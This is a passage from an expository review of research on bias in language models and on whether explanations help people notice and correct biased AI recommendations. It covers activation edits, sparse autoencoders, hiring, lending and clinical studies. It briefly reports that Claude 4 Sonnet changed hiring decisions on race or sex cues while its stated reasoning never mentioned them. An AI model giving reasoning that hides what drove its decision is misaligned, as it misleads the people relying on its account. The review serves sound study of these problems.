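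Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used this to edit models while they assessed CVs. They took a set of short invented scenarios, averaged the activations for those about Black people and for those about White people, and subtracted one average from the other. After some rescaling, the result is a direction u for race. They found one for sex in the same way. The edit to an activation v is then

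v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

where v·u measures how far v lies along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If Black candidates average 3 on this scale and White candidates average −1, the midpoint is 1. A CV that scores 2.5 has 1.5 subtracted, so everyone ends up at 1, and everything at right angles to the direction stays as it was. The edit applies at every layer and every word. Explanation-guided training would require retraining the model, but this edit works on a finished one.

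In simple tests with instructions not to discriminate, four open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download) had racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or by asking for only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, even though the instructions against discrimination stayed in place. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. All the gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the company's statements about diversity made little difference.

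With the company description added, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Asking for reasoning first removed the gaps, but telling the models to pick the top 10% brought them back. The reasoning did not reveal the bias. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the signals of race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

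Editing the four open-weight models cut the gaps to under 2.5 points in every case and usually to under 1. The edits worked even though the directions came from invented scenarios and not from CVs. When CVs had no names and only a college alumni network indicated race, models favoured candidates in the networks of Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, over those from Georgetown or Emory. An edit built from explicit signals of race reduced this gap too, which is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college and not just judging its prestige.

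The cost varied by model. The table gives scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge.

| Model | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

A fall of 3.7 points is substantial for a model that a company also uses for other work. A cruder edit, which set the position along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Employers who use a commercial model over the internet cannot make either edit because they cannot access its activations.

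### Splitting activations into features

To find a direction for race, one has to suspect race in the first place. A sparse autoencoder needs no such suspicion. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few items from a large stock of features:

activation ≈ constant + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

Each w is a fixed direction representing one feature, and the matching z measures how strongly that feature is present. Training keeps almost all the z values at zero for any one word. People or language models then label each feature by reading the passages where it is strongest.

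*Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features to two small Gemma 2 models reading hospital discharge notes. The features' existing labels were often wrong for medical text. For example, a feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to text about heart valve replacement. After relabelling the features, the researchers looked for ones that predicted whether a patient was Black or white, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race.

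In each model, the feature that best predicted a patient's race responded to phrases such as "African American" and to conditions more common in Black patients, but also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Given a note about a Black patient and one about a white patient, this feature alone would correctly tell which was which 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger. A reader could not have learned from the models' stated reasoning that they grouped these things together.

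To see whether the feature affected decisions, Ahsan and Wallace turned it up while the models judged whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Turning up features for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. The prompt required the models to state the patient's race on the first line, but they never cited race as a factor in their reasoning. These figures don't estimate how much race matters in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention partly for how often it produced a "yes". They do show that the feature can change a model's answer without the model citing race in its reasoning.

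The researchers then switched the feature off. They first asked the models to invent patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black.

| Condition | No change | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Here the intervention lowered the share more than the instruction did, though a lower share is not always better, since fibroids are more common in Black women. The result did not carry over to more realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace gave the models real notes with "African-American" or "white" inserted and asked whether the patient was at risk of a condition. They also asked whether patients in standard scenarios should get pain medication. Race made a significant difference in all five tests. For fibroids, describing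 the patient as African-American raised the odds of a "yes" by about two thirds.

Switching off all seven to nine race-related features reduced the racial gap in these answers slightly in two of the five tests and not at all in the others. A one-line instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four tests, but for cocaine abuse it seemed to overcorrect.

This is almost the reverse of the hiring results, where instructions failed and editing worked. The studies differ in too many ways to say exactly why. Karvonen and Marks edited larger models at every layer, using a direction found by comparing groups. Ahsan and Wallace used smaller models and mostly changed one layer, although changing five did not help. They suggest that in complex clinical text, race may be spread over many features and mixed up with medical concepts. If so, removing all information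 about race would also remove information that doctors need, and someone would have to decide whether each medical feature was a proxy for race.

### Which groups do current models favour?

The gaps in favour of women and Black candidates contrast with older research on discrimination by employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of CVs that were identical except for names typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose White names more often by 2.12 points, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in a large experiment on American companies. When the two candidates in a pair got different answers, the model chose the White name 953 times and the Black name 443 times (McNemar statistic 186).

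Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most also favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by as much as 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues describe these results as a reversal between generations of models, though only one model represents the older generation. The preference for women also extends beyond American CVs. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found it in five models that assessed Japanese CVs in Japanese, and explicit instructions to be fair did not remove it.

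Disabled candidates have not benefited in the same way. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, asked 29 models to choose between pairs of candidates for 177 occupations. Each CV stated the candidate's sex, race and disability status. The table compares post-trained models, which developers have adapted to instructions and human preferences, with human employers in earlier experiments.

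| Candidate | Language models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +13% | +4% |
| Black, compared with White | +9% | −32% |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | −6% | −41% |

The figures are relative differences in how often candidates succeed, not percentage points, and they combine the separate results for each model. (Pooling all the decisions gives 8% for Black candidates.) The comparison is rough because the human employers were answering applications rather than choosing between two CVs. A forced choice may also magnify a slight preference, since that preference can decide the outcome whenever two candidates are close.

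These preferences come largely from post-training. In ten pairs of models compared before and after post-training, the advantages of women and Black candidates grew to about five times their original size, and the disability penalty grew to two and a half times. But post-training also made the models respond much more to everything else on the CV, and the weights on qualifications such as education and experience grew to between 3.4 and 4.5 times their original size. Relative to qualifications, sex and race therefore came to matter somewhat more, and disability came to matter less.

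The activations show a similar pattern. Wang, Shen and Thaler changed one label on a CV, for instance from non-disabled to disabled, and measured how much this moved each layer towards choosing that candidate. In the last layer of Olmo 3 32B, post-training changed this effect by +0.44 for being Black, +0.27 for being female and −0.08 for being disabled. The researchers link this to the safety part of the training data, where passages in favour of equal treatment were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by adding such passages and retraining the model.

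Examining a model's inner workings cannot show whether an advantage for a historically disadvantaged group is unjustified, because that is a moral and legal question. Gao and colleagues think a screening tool should favour neither group. Someone could defend the advantage as making up for discrimination elsewhere, but the tool gives the same advantage to candidates who never faced any, and an employer who reads only the stated reasoning would not know about it.

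### Is an internal difference a bias?

In Olmo 3, activations and decisions showed the same pattern, but sometimes only the activations differ. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with names typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.27% of the applicants with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, 12 favoring the White name and 10 the Black name, which gives a McNemar statistic of 0.05. Yet the average difference in activations between paired applications grew from layer to layer and almost disappeared only at the very end.

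To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers multiplied it and added it to the model's activations for individual applicants. Adding it at 40 times its natural size in certain middle layers turned almost all of 32 approvals for applicants with White names into refusals. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction for approved applicants with Black names had little effect. Qwen2.5 14B showed the reverse pattern, and Llama 3.1 8B gave no reliable results. The researchers found no feature for race using a sparse autoencoder, which fits the suggestion that models can spread such information over many features.

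Tripathy and Buckmann argue that equal outcomes are therefore not enough and that auditors should also test a model's internals. Their experiment shows that the model could use information about race, but not that it does. The natural difference between names of different races was only about 1% of the size of the activations, and the experiment multiplied it by 40, which no real application would do. Differences between names of the same race had much less effect, which suggests that the model responds to race and not just to any change of name. But those differences were also smaller, so multiplying them by 40 changed the activations less.

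Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, define a model as biased if an irrelevant trait such as race affects how it internally represents a person's abilities, even if its answers stay the same. They found an internal direction for expertise by comparing statements from experts and novices. Shifting Gemma 2 9B towards the novice end of this direction cut its hiring rate from 78% to 53%. When users mentioned their race, sex or income while asking a professional question, their position along this direction varied more than the reading level of the answers did.

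The evidence for this apparent hidden bias is weak. The caption to the main results reports no significant differences by gender or race, and the differences by income also appeared in the answers, where an ordinary test could find them.

If bias means a difference in how a system treats people or how well it works for them, an internal difference alone is not bias. A model that can read must process different names differently, and it needs some representation of race to understand a complaint about racial discrimination or to follow an instruction to ignore race. A recruiter is not biased just because they notice a candidate's race. In medicine, a patient's race is sometimes relevant to their care, which is why Ahsan and Wallace did not want to remove that information entirely.

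The better argument for examining internals is that a model with equal outcomes in one test may show a gap in another. Mistral Small 24B looked nearly fair until Karvonen and Marks added a company description. Their edit to the model's internals reduced the resulting gap, which shows that the gap depended on a representation of race. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage applications all followed one simple format, so a gap could appear in more realistic ones. An internal difference is therefore a reason to run paired-input tests in more settings. It would be a much more useful warning if researchers could show that models with larger internal differences later show larger gaps in real use, but none of these studies tested that.

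## Do people notice a model's bias when they see its explanations?

An explanation that shows a model's bias helps only if the reader notices the bias, and noticing bias is different from deciding well. One loan officer may realise that a model marks women down and follow it anyway. Another may suspect nothing but approve more women than the model recommends because they are lenient. The answer also depends on how researchers measure noticing. Asking people directly about fairness can make them suspicious, while an optional comment box misses people who noticed something but didn't write it down.

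### Direct bias and bias through a proxy

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) compared a model that used gender with one that used a proxy for it. They asked 350 American adults, recruited online, to judge whether applicants for small loans would repay on time.

The loan records came from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending website, but the researchers added the bias. They gave each borrower an invented gender, chosen so that 60% of men and 40% of women repaid on time. For the proxy version, they also gave each borrower a university, which was sometimes a women's college. Logistic regressions trained on these records rated women or graduates of women's colleges as less likely to repay. Participants saw either an applicant's gender or their university, never both, along with five other details such as occupation and loan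 size.

A bar chart showed 206 of the participants how far each of these details pushed the prediction towards repayment or late payment. The bars came directly from the model's weights rather than from an approximation, so if people missed the bias, inaccurate explanations were not the reason.

The experiment had four stages:

1. Participants assessed ten applicants, with the model's prediction in front of them. The model predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time.
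2. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the system was fair across genders, and ticked their reasons for any disagreements with it. Until then, nobody had mentioned fairness to them.
3. They learned that the model was biased. Some also learned which universities were mostly attended by women.
4. They assessed ten more applicants and rated the system again.

Goyal and colleagues measured the fairness of the decisions by dividing the approval rate for women by the rate for men. This ratio is 1 when demographic parity holds, and it was about 0.67 for the model alone.

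When the model used gender, people who saw explanations rated the model 0.89 points less fair than people who did not, and were 33 percentage points more likely to tick unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it. When the model used university, explanations did not significantly change the fairness rating (+0.11 points) or how often people ticked unfairness.

In both versions, people who saw explanations followed the model's bias more closely. The approval ratio fell by 0.13 with direct bias and by 0.10 with the proxy, because the approval rate for women fell by 13 and 7 percentage points, respectively. The rate for men did not change significantly. So the people who were better at recognizing the bias still made less equal decisions, although every group's decisions were fairer than those of the model alone.

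The participants' written comments suggest how this happened. Without explanations, people relied on their own opinions of universities, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With explanations, some adopted the model's opinion and wrote that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good college. When the chart included gender, many people wrote that they were trying to ignore it. But they still had to work out what the prediction would have been without gender, which the chart did not show.

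### What if someone tells them about the bias?

In the third stage, all participants learned that the model had predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. They also learned about the "80% rule", under which a disadvantaged group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. In the proxy version, some then saw a chart of how strongly each university was associated with women or men. The others learned only that systems can discriminate through proxies, such as zip codes for race.

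The table shows how ratings and decisions changed between the first ten applicants and the second ten. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| What participants learned | Gender: fairness rating | Gender: approval ratio | University: fairness rating | University: approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bias, no explanations | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| The bias and the link to universities, no explanations | | | −0.42* | +0.06 |
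| The bias, with explanations | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| The bias and the link to universities, with explanations | | | −0.66* | +0.16* |

Disclosure helped most when the bias came through a proxy, the university, especially when people could see in the chart how heavily the model weighted it. When the bias was direct, people who had seen explanations already rated the model as unfair, so disclosure could add little.

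The gain of 0.16 in the approval ratio overstates the improvement, because explanations had first lowered the ratio. People with explanations and full disclosure rated the proxy model 0.46 points less fair than people with neither, but their approval ratio was only 0.03 higher, which is not a significant difference. The disclosure didn't sway some people, one of whom wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

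Every participant received some disclosure before the second ten applicants, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of disclosure from the effects of practice or of having just answered a question about gender. Disclosure also requires someone to have already measured the gap in approval rates and found the proxy. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the model would then be better, but note that a company renting a model over the internet may be unable to do so.

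### Sixty hiring decisions

Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, exposed people to a much more blatant bias. Participants played a hiring manager who chose between two candidates 60 times. They made the first 20 choices alone, the next 20 with a recommendation from what they believed was an AI, and the last 20 alone again. Each candidate had scores for experience, education, references and soft skills, and a photograph, which was the only sign of their gender.

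In 14 of the 20 pairs with recommendations, one candidate was a man and the other a woman. For half the groups, the system always recommended the man in these mixed pairs, and for the other half it always recommended the woman. Some participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that candidate B would have been recommended with a higher education score. These explanations were false for mixed pairs, where gender alone determined the recommendation. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a plausible explanation that hides a bias, not whether an accurate one would expose it.

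When the candidates had comparable qualifications, participants agreed with the recommendation about 70% of the time, compared with about half the time for someone who ignored it. Explanations did not significantly affect agreement or trust.

Only 8 of 294 participants reported any systematic bias. The question was optional and asked only whether they had noticed anything about the tool, so more may have suspected bias. But about 65% made a substantive comment, and 51 people tried to work out the tool's rule. They guessed, for example, that it gave extra weight to education or soft skills, or that it preferred the candidate on the left.

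The recommendations still affected participants in the last 20 decisions, after the system had stopped giving any. Participants who had seen no explanations shifted towards the gender that the system had favoured, while those who had seen explanations shifted away from it. Almost none of them mentioned any bias, but Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked resistance, perhaps because people were dimly aware of the bias.

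The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the analysis used only pairs of candidates with equal total scores, which left 130 participants in four groups of 31 to 37. Kuhl and Bush had also predicted a shift towards the system's bias, so the reversal needs to be replicated. Even if the effect is real, a manager who starts to favour women after working with a system that favoured men is still biased.

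### Why single cases hide a pattern

A user who sees one explanation at a time can find a difference between groups only by remembering earlier cases and comparing them.

In the loan experiment, remembering every case would not have helped participants detect the bias from the results. The model approved two of five women and three of five men in the first ten cases. A model that chose five of those ten applicants at random would approve two women or fewer exactly half the time. Someone would need to see nearly 200 applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between approval rates of 40% and 60% with a standard statistical test. Participants who noticed the direct bias were therefore probably reacting to the word "gender" in the chart rather than to unequal results. The chart contained no such word when the model used a proxy.

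Participants in the hiring experiment saw ample evidence of the system's bias. It favoured the same gender in all 14 mixed pairs, which would happen only about once in 8,000 times if it chose by tossing a coin. But participants could find this pattern only if they thought of counting by gender, and six pairs in which both candidates had the same gender interrupted the sequence. The explanations drew their attention to the candidates' scores instead.

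Hsee and Li (2022), in *A Framing Effect in the Judgment of Discrimination*, also found that people judging discrimination overlook information that they could infer but do not see. For instance, someone who sees only the applicants that a firm accepted may not work out what the rejected ones must have been like. A loan officer reading one explanation is in a similar position, because they do not see the other applicants.

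A plausible reason can stop people from looking for bias. An officer who reads that an applicant's university counted against them may accept the refusal without asking who attends that university. People have even less reason to look further when the recommendation matches their own view. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants first predicted whether university students would drop out, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. They spent 46% less time on this second step when the AI agreed with them.

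Many of those participants barely read the explanations, spending less than five seconds on this step in 44.8% of cases. Spillner and colleagues had hidden an instruction in one explanation telling readers to choose the wrong answer, and 87% missed it. They concede that this was a badly designed test of effort because they had placed the instruction in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. People who decided quickly were also no less accurate. But a reader who skims can get the right answer about a student and still miss a sign of bias.

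One response is to show people the pattern of bias directly instead of expecting them to infer it. Daish and colleagues did this with a chart of a parole model's ethnic bias, and dashboards of group measures do the same.

### Trust and satisfaction are poor tests of an explanation

A company might test its explanations by asking users whether they trust the system, are satisfied, or feel they understand it. When a model is biased, an explanation that hides the bias can score higher on all three questions than one that reveals it.

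Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, studied whether people notice a model's bias when they see its explanations. Few of the 818 participants were experts in machine learning. They saw loan recommendations from a model that was trained on American census records and used sex as one of its five inputs. In a test, the model recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Participants saw its recommendations for three men, three women, and a man and a woman who differed only in sex but received different recommendations.

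In the first part, 438 people each saw one of six designs: LIME, two SHAP charts, anchors, ELI5 (a table of coloured rows showing each input's contribution) and Ceteris-Paribus profiles (graphs of how the prediction would change with each input). The study measured understanding with questions that had right answers, such as which inputs had pushed the model towards refusal. The table gives average scores, and higher scores mean more of each quality.

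| Design | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP, waterfall chart | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP, single bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-Paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People trusted the model most with the two designs they understood least. Individuals with better understanding also tended to trust the model less, though the correlation was modest (−0.28). Perceived bias accounted for nearly all of this link. Each extra point of understanding went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplied together, these give a fall of 0.63 points of trust through perceived bias for each point of understanding. After the researchers controlled for perceived bias, understanding had no significant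 link with trust.

Such correlations cannot establish what causes what, so Kaufman and colleagues ran three controlled comparisons. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit values to the Ceteris-Paribus graphs | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
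| Using a design meant to make the bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the first comparison, a clearer explanation justifiably lowered trust. In the other two, trust rose, once because the model had become fairer and once because its bias had become harder to see. A company that looked only at trust could not tell these two cases apart. Trust also depended on things unrelated to the explanation. People trusted the model far more (by 1.26 standard deviations) when they expected it to give them a loan or agreed that it should refuse them.

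Asking people whether they understood is unreliable, because their own estimates had a correlation of only 0.33 with their actual understanding. In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, explanations made the proxy model seem 0.69 points more predictable on a five-point scale, but did not help people notice that it was biased.

Satisfaction can mislead in the same way. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, less often than if it had predicted that everyone would pass (94.8%).

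Eighty-three people saw the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw each candidate's profile and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw the model's accuracy. A third saw all this plus charts of the candidate's scores and three similar candidates with their actual exam results. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed the rule. The similar candidates' results even helped to conceal it, because many Black men had in fact passed.

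The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Its average satisfaction and trust scores were 34.2 and 25.3, compared with 26.4 and 16.8 in the group with the least information. Of the 28 people in that group, 12 wrote about problems with race or gender, a higher proportion than in either of the other groups. No one in any group worked out the rule, and one participant called the model fair because "it has no racial or gender bias".

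A better test is to show people a biased model and a fair one with the same kind of explanation and see whether they can tell the models apart. The second comparison by Kaufman and colleagues comes close to this, using a design they had built to be easy to understand. With a difference of 0.33 standard deviations, a person rating the biased model would report more bias than another person rating the fairer one only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some people judged even the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age. If a proxy replaced sex, people would probably find it even harder to tell the models apart.

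## Do explanations make the final decisions fairer when the model is biased?

In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, people who saw that the model used gender rated it as less fair, but then approved fewer women than people who saw no explanation did. Researchers therefore have to measure decisions to find out whether explanations help. Measuring only the gap between groups is not enough, because it can shrink in more than one way. A recruiter may spot the model's mistakes about women and correct them, which requires telling good advice from bad. But a recruiter who rejects the model's advice about women more often, whether or not it is right, can shrink the gap just as much.

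### Two explanations of the same advice

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how explanations affect people's sense of fairness and, through it, their decisions. They recruited 600 people online, gave each of them 14 short biographies, and asked whether each biography belonged to a professor or a teacher. Companies that recruit online face the same task when they decide whom to show a job advert. Participants saw a model's answer for every biography and earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

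A third of the participants saw only the model's answers. The rest also saw highlighted words, with one colour for words that pointed to "professor" and another for words that pointed to "teacher". The highlights came from two models. One could use only words related to the job, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other could use only words that predict a person's gender, which included pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also "dance" and "engineering". The researchers picked biographies on which the two models agreed, so everyone received the same advice and only the explanations differed.

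The advice followed stereotypes. It labelled six of the seven women as teachers and six of the seven men as professors, and was wrong about three of the six in each case. It was right about the remaining woman, a professor, and the remaining man, a teacher. Someone who always followed the advice would have been right 57% of the time, and would have mistaken three of the four female professors for teachers but none of the three male professors.

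| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Perceived fairness of the model (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between women and men in the share of professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Larger | 9.7 points |
| Gap between women and men in the share of teachers mistaken for professors | 19.0 points | Larger | Smaller |

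Explanations that featured gendered words halved one of the gaps, and those that featured job-related words widened both. Neither kind significantly changed accuracy, and participants who saw no explanation were barely more accurate than the advice.

People who saw gendered words in the explanations rejected the model's advice more often, especially when it matched a stereotype. If the model labelled a woman a teacher, they were more likely to call her a professor, whether or not she was one. They also mistook more male professors for teachers, so the gap shrank partly because they made more mistakes about men. People who saw job-related words relied too much on the model. They corrected fewer of its mistakes about male teachers than people without explanations did, and the stereotyped errors remained.

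A gap can shrink even when participants' judgement doesn't improve. The model labelled six women as teachers, but three of them were professors. Suppose a participant overrides two of these six labels at random. On average, this corrects the label of one professor and mislabels one teacher as a professor, so accuracy stays the same. But the share of female professors mistaken for teachers falls from 75% to 50%.

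An employer advertising academic jobs might be happy with that trade-off, because fewer female professors would miss the advert. But the benefit depends on knowing the direction of the bias and on the model being wrong often enough. If five of the six women had really been teachers, the same random overrides would have produced five new mistakes for every one they corrected.

The highlighted words could not help participants do better because they showed whether the model had used gender, but participants needed to know whether a particular woman was a professor. A model can be right or wrong about her whether it uses gendered words or only job-related ones.

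People who thought the model was less fair were also no better at telling its good advice from its bad. Those who rated it least fair rejected 52% of its advice, compared with 31% among those who rated it fairest, but the extra rejections were split about equally between good and bad advice. Fairness ratings also differed by a whole point between two models that gave identical advice on these biographies. A company that wanted people to accept stereotyped recommendations could therefore explain them with job-related words.

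Schoeffer and colleagues note that a real model might highlight gendered words in one case and job-related words in the next, whereas each of their participants saw only one kind. They also chose the biographies so that every mistake matched a stereotype. This selection suits a test of whether people correct such mistakes, but the gaps would differ in size in ordinary use.

### When people learn the bias from the explanation

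People do not always resist a model's advice when they see a protected attribute in its explanation. Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, asked people to act as travel agents bidding for one-night stays in New York. The listings came from Airbnb and stated the host's race along with details such as the number of beds and the review scores. Each host had a secret minimum price. A bid below it earned nothing, while a successful bid earned the participant half of what remained of the client's budget. The best bid was therefore the host's minimum, which the AI tried to predict.

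In the real listings, Black hosts charged less than white hosts. Even among listings matched on size, reviews, neighbourhood and a few other features, the average price was $135 for Black hosts and $162 for white hosts. The researchers trained a high-bias model, which was free to reproduce such differences, and a second model that had to give the two groups similar predictions. Some participants saw SHAP values as background colours, red for details that raised the predicted price and blue for details that lowered it. With the high-bias model, the colours consistently showed that having a Black host lowered the prediction by a relatively large amount.

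The researchers kept data from the 459 people who had paid attention. For each person, they subtracted the average bid to white hosts from the average bid to Black hosts, both as a share of the client's budget. The table gives the median differences in percentage points, and a negative number means lower bids to Black hosts than to white hosts.

| | Two nearly identical listings | All ten listings |
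|---|---|---|
| Low-bias model | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| High-bias model | −3.2 | −8.2 |
| Either model, without explanations | 0 | −1.1 |
| Either model, with explanations | −3.6 | −2.3 |

Explanations made the bids less fair, and the effect was statistically significant for both the pair of similar listings (p = 0.032) and all ten listings (p = 0.025). On a budget of $200, a difference of 3.6 points is about $7. The result for the pair is more striking because participants had a clear cue to treat the hosts equally. They saw the two listings one after the other, with a note that the second was very similar but had a host of a different race.

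These comparisons combine the two models, so the results show that explanations made bids less fair on average, but not how much less fair they made the bids of people using the high-bias model, which is the case that matters most here.

To find out how the bias got into the bids, the researchers measured how far the AI moved each participant away from what people bid without it:

influence = (participant's bid − average unaided bid) ÷ (AI's prediction − average unaided bid)

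If unaided people bid $150 for a listing, the AI predicts $110 and a participant bids $130, the influence is 0.5, because the participant moved halfway from the unaided bid to the prediction. When the prediction was below the unaided bid, participants followed the high-bias model more closely for Black hosts than for white ones. Explanations seemed to widen this gap, though the evidence for that was weaker (p = 0.061).

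Wang, Liang and Yin suggest that the explanations made the bias look justified, as though the AI had found a hidden pattern in the data. The payment scheme may have encouraged this view. If Black hosts do accept less, a bidder who learns this from an explanation can make money from it. Seeing "she" highlighted in a biography offers no such obvious advantage, which might be why people resisted the model's bias in the biography experiment but went along with it in the bidding one. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways, including the protected attribute.

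Two findings are more encouraging. The bids were less biased than the AI's own predictions, so people did correct some of the bias. When participants then bid on ten more listings without the AI, the groups did not differ significantly. In Kuhl and Bush's hiring experiment, by contrast, the recommendations still affected people who no longer received them. Wang, Liang and Yin point out that ten listings, with no feedback on which bids had succeeded, may not have been enough for anyone to learn from the AI. They also caution that the stakes were low and that few participants were Black.

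### Heat maps and biased diagnoses

Most of the people in these experiments had no expertise in the task, but researchers at the University of Michigan ran a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. The trial was published in the medical journal JAMA, and the university's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes what the clinicians saw.

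Each clinician received nine descriptions of real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure. Two cases had no AI prediction and served as a baseline. Six had predictions, three from a sound model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

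About half the clinicians (226) also saw a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. For the biased models, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who read such a map correctly would have had good reason to ignore the prediction.

Without the AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

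| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With a biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but this difference could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Within that range, the heat maps could have offset nearly two thirds of the harm from the biased model or added to it, so the trial does not prove that they are useless against bias. They are very unlikely to be a full remedy, though, because even clinicians who saw them did clearly worse with the biased model than with no AI.

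The heat maps also improved accuracy by about 1.5 points when the model was sound, not much less than the 2.3 points when its reasoning was bad. If they helped mainly by exposing bad reasoning, the difference should have been much larger. Sarah Jabbour, the trial's first author, said that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating" as well as the explanation itself. A clinician can't tell just from a bright patch over a bone that the model is estimating the patient's age.

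These figures measure accuracy, and the trial did not report a gap between groups. Even so, trusting a biased model can make decisions less fair. If a model overdiagnoses pneumonia in people over 80 and is sound for everyone else, clinicians' trust in it harms only patients over 80. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gave the example of a model trained on records in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. The model could learn to treat being female as a sign of low risk, and clinicians who relied on it would repeat the error with new patients.

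Even without a planted bias, heat maps may add little for specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a medical review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

### The case for showing people the bias itself

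Daish and colleagues got the most favourable results in their parole experiment, where they showed people a chart of the model's supposed ethnic bias and how much each input contributed to that bias.

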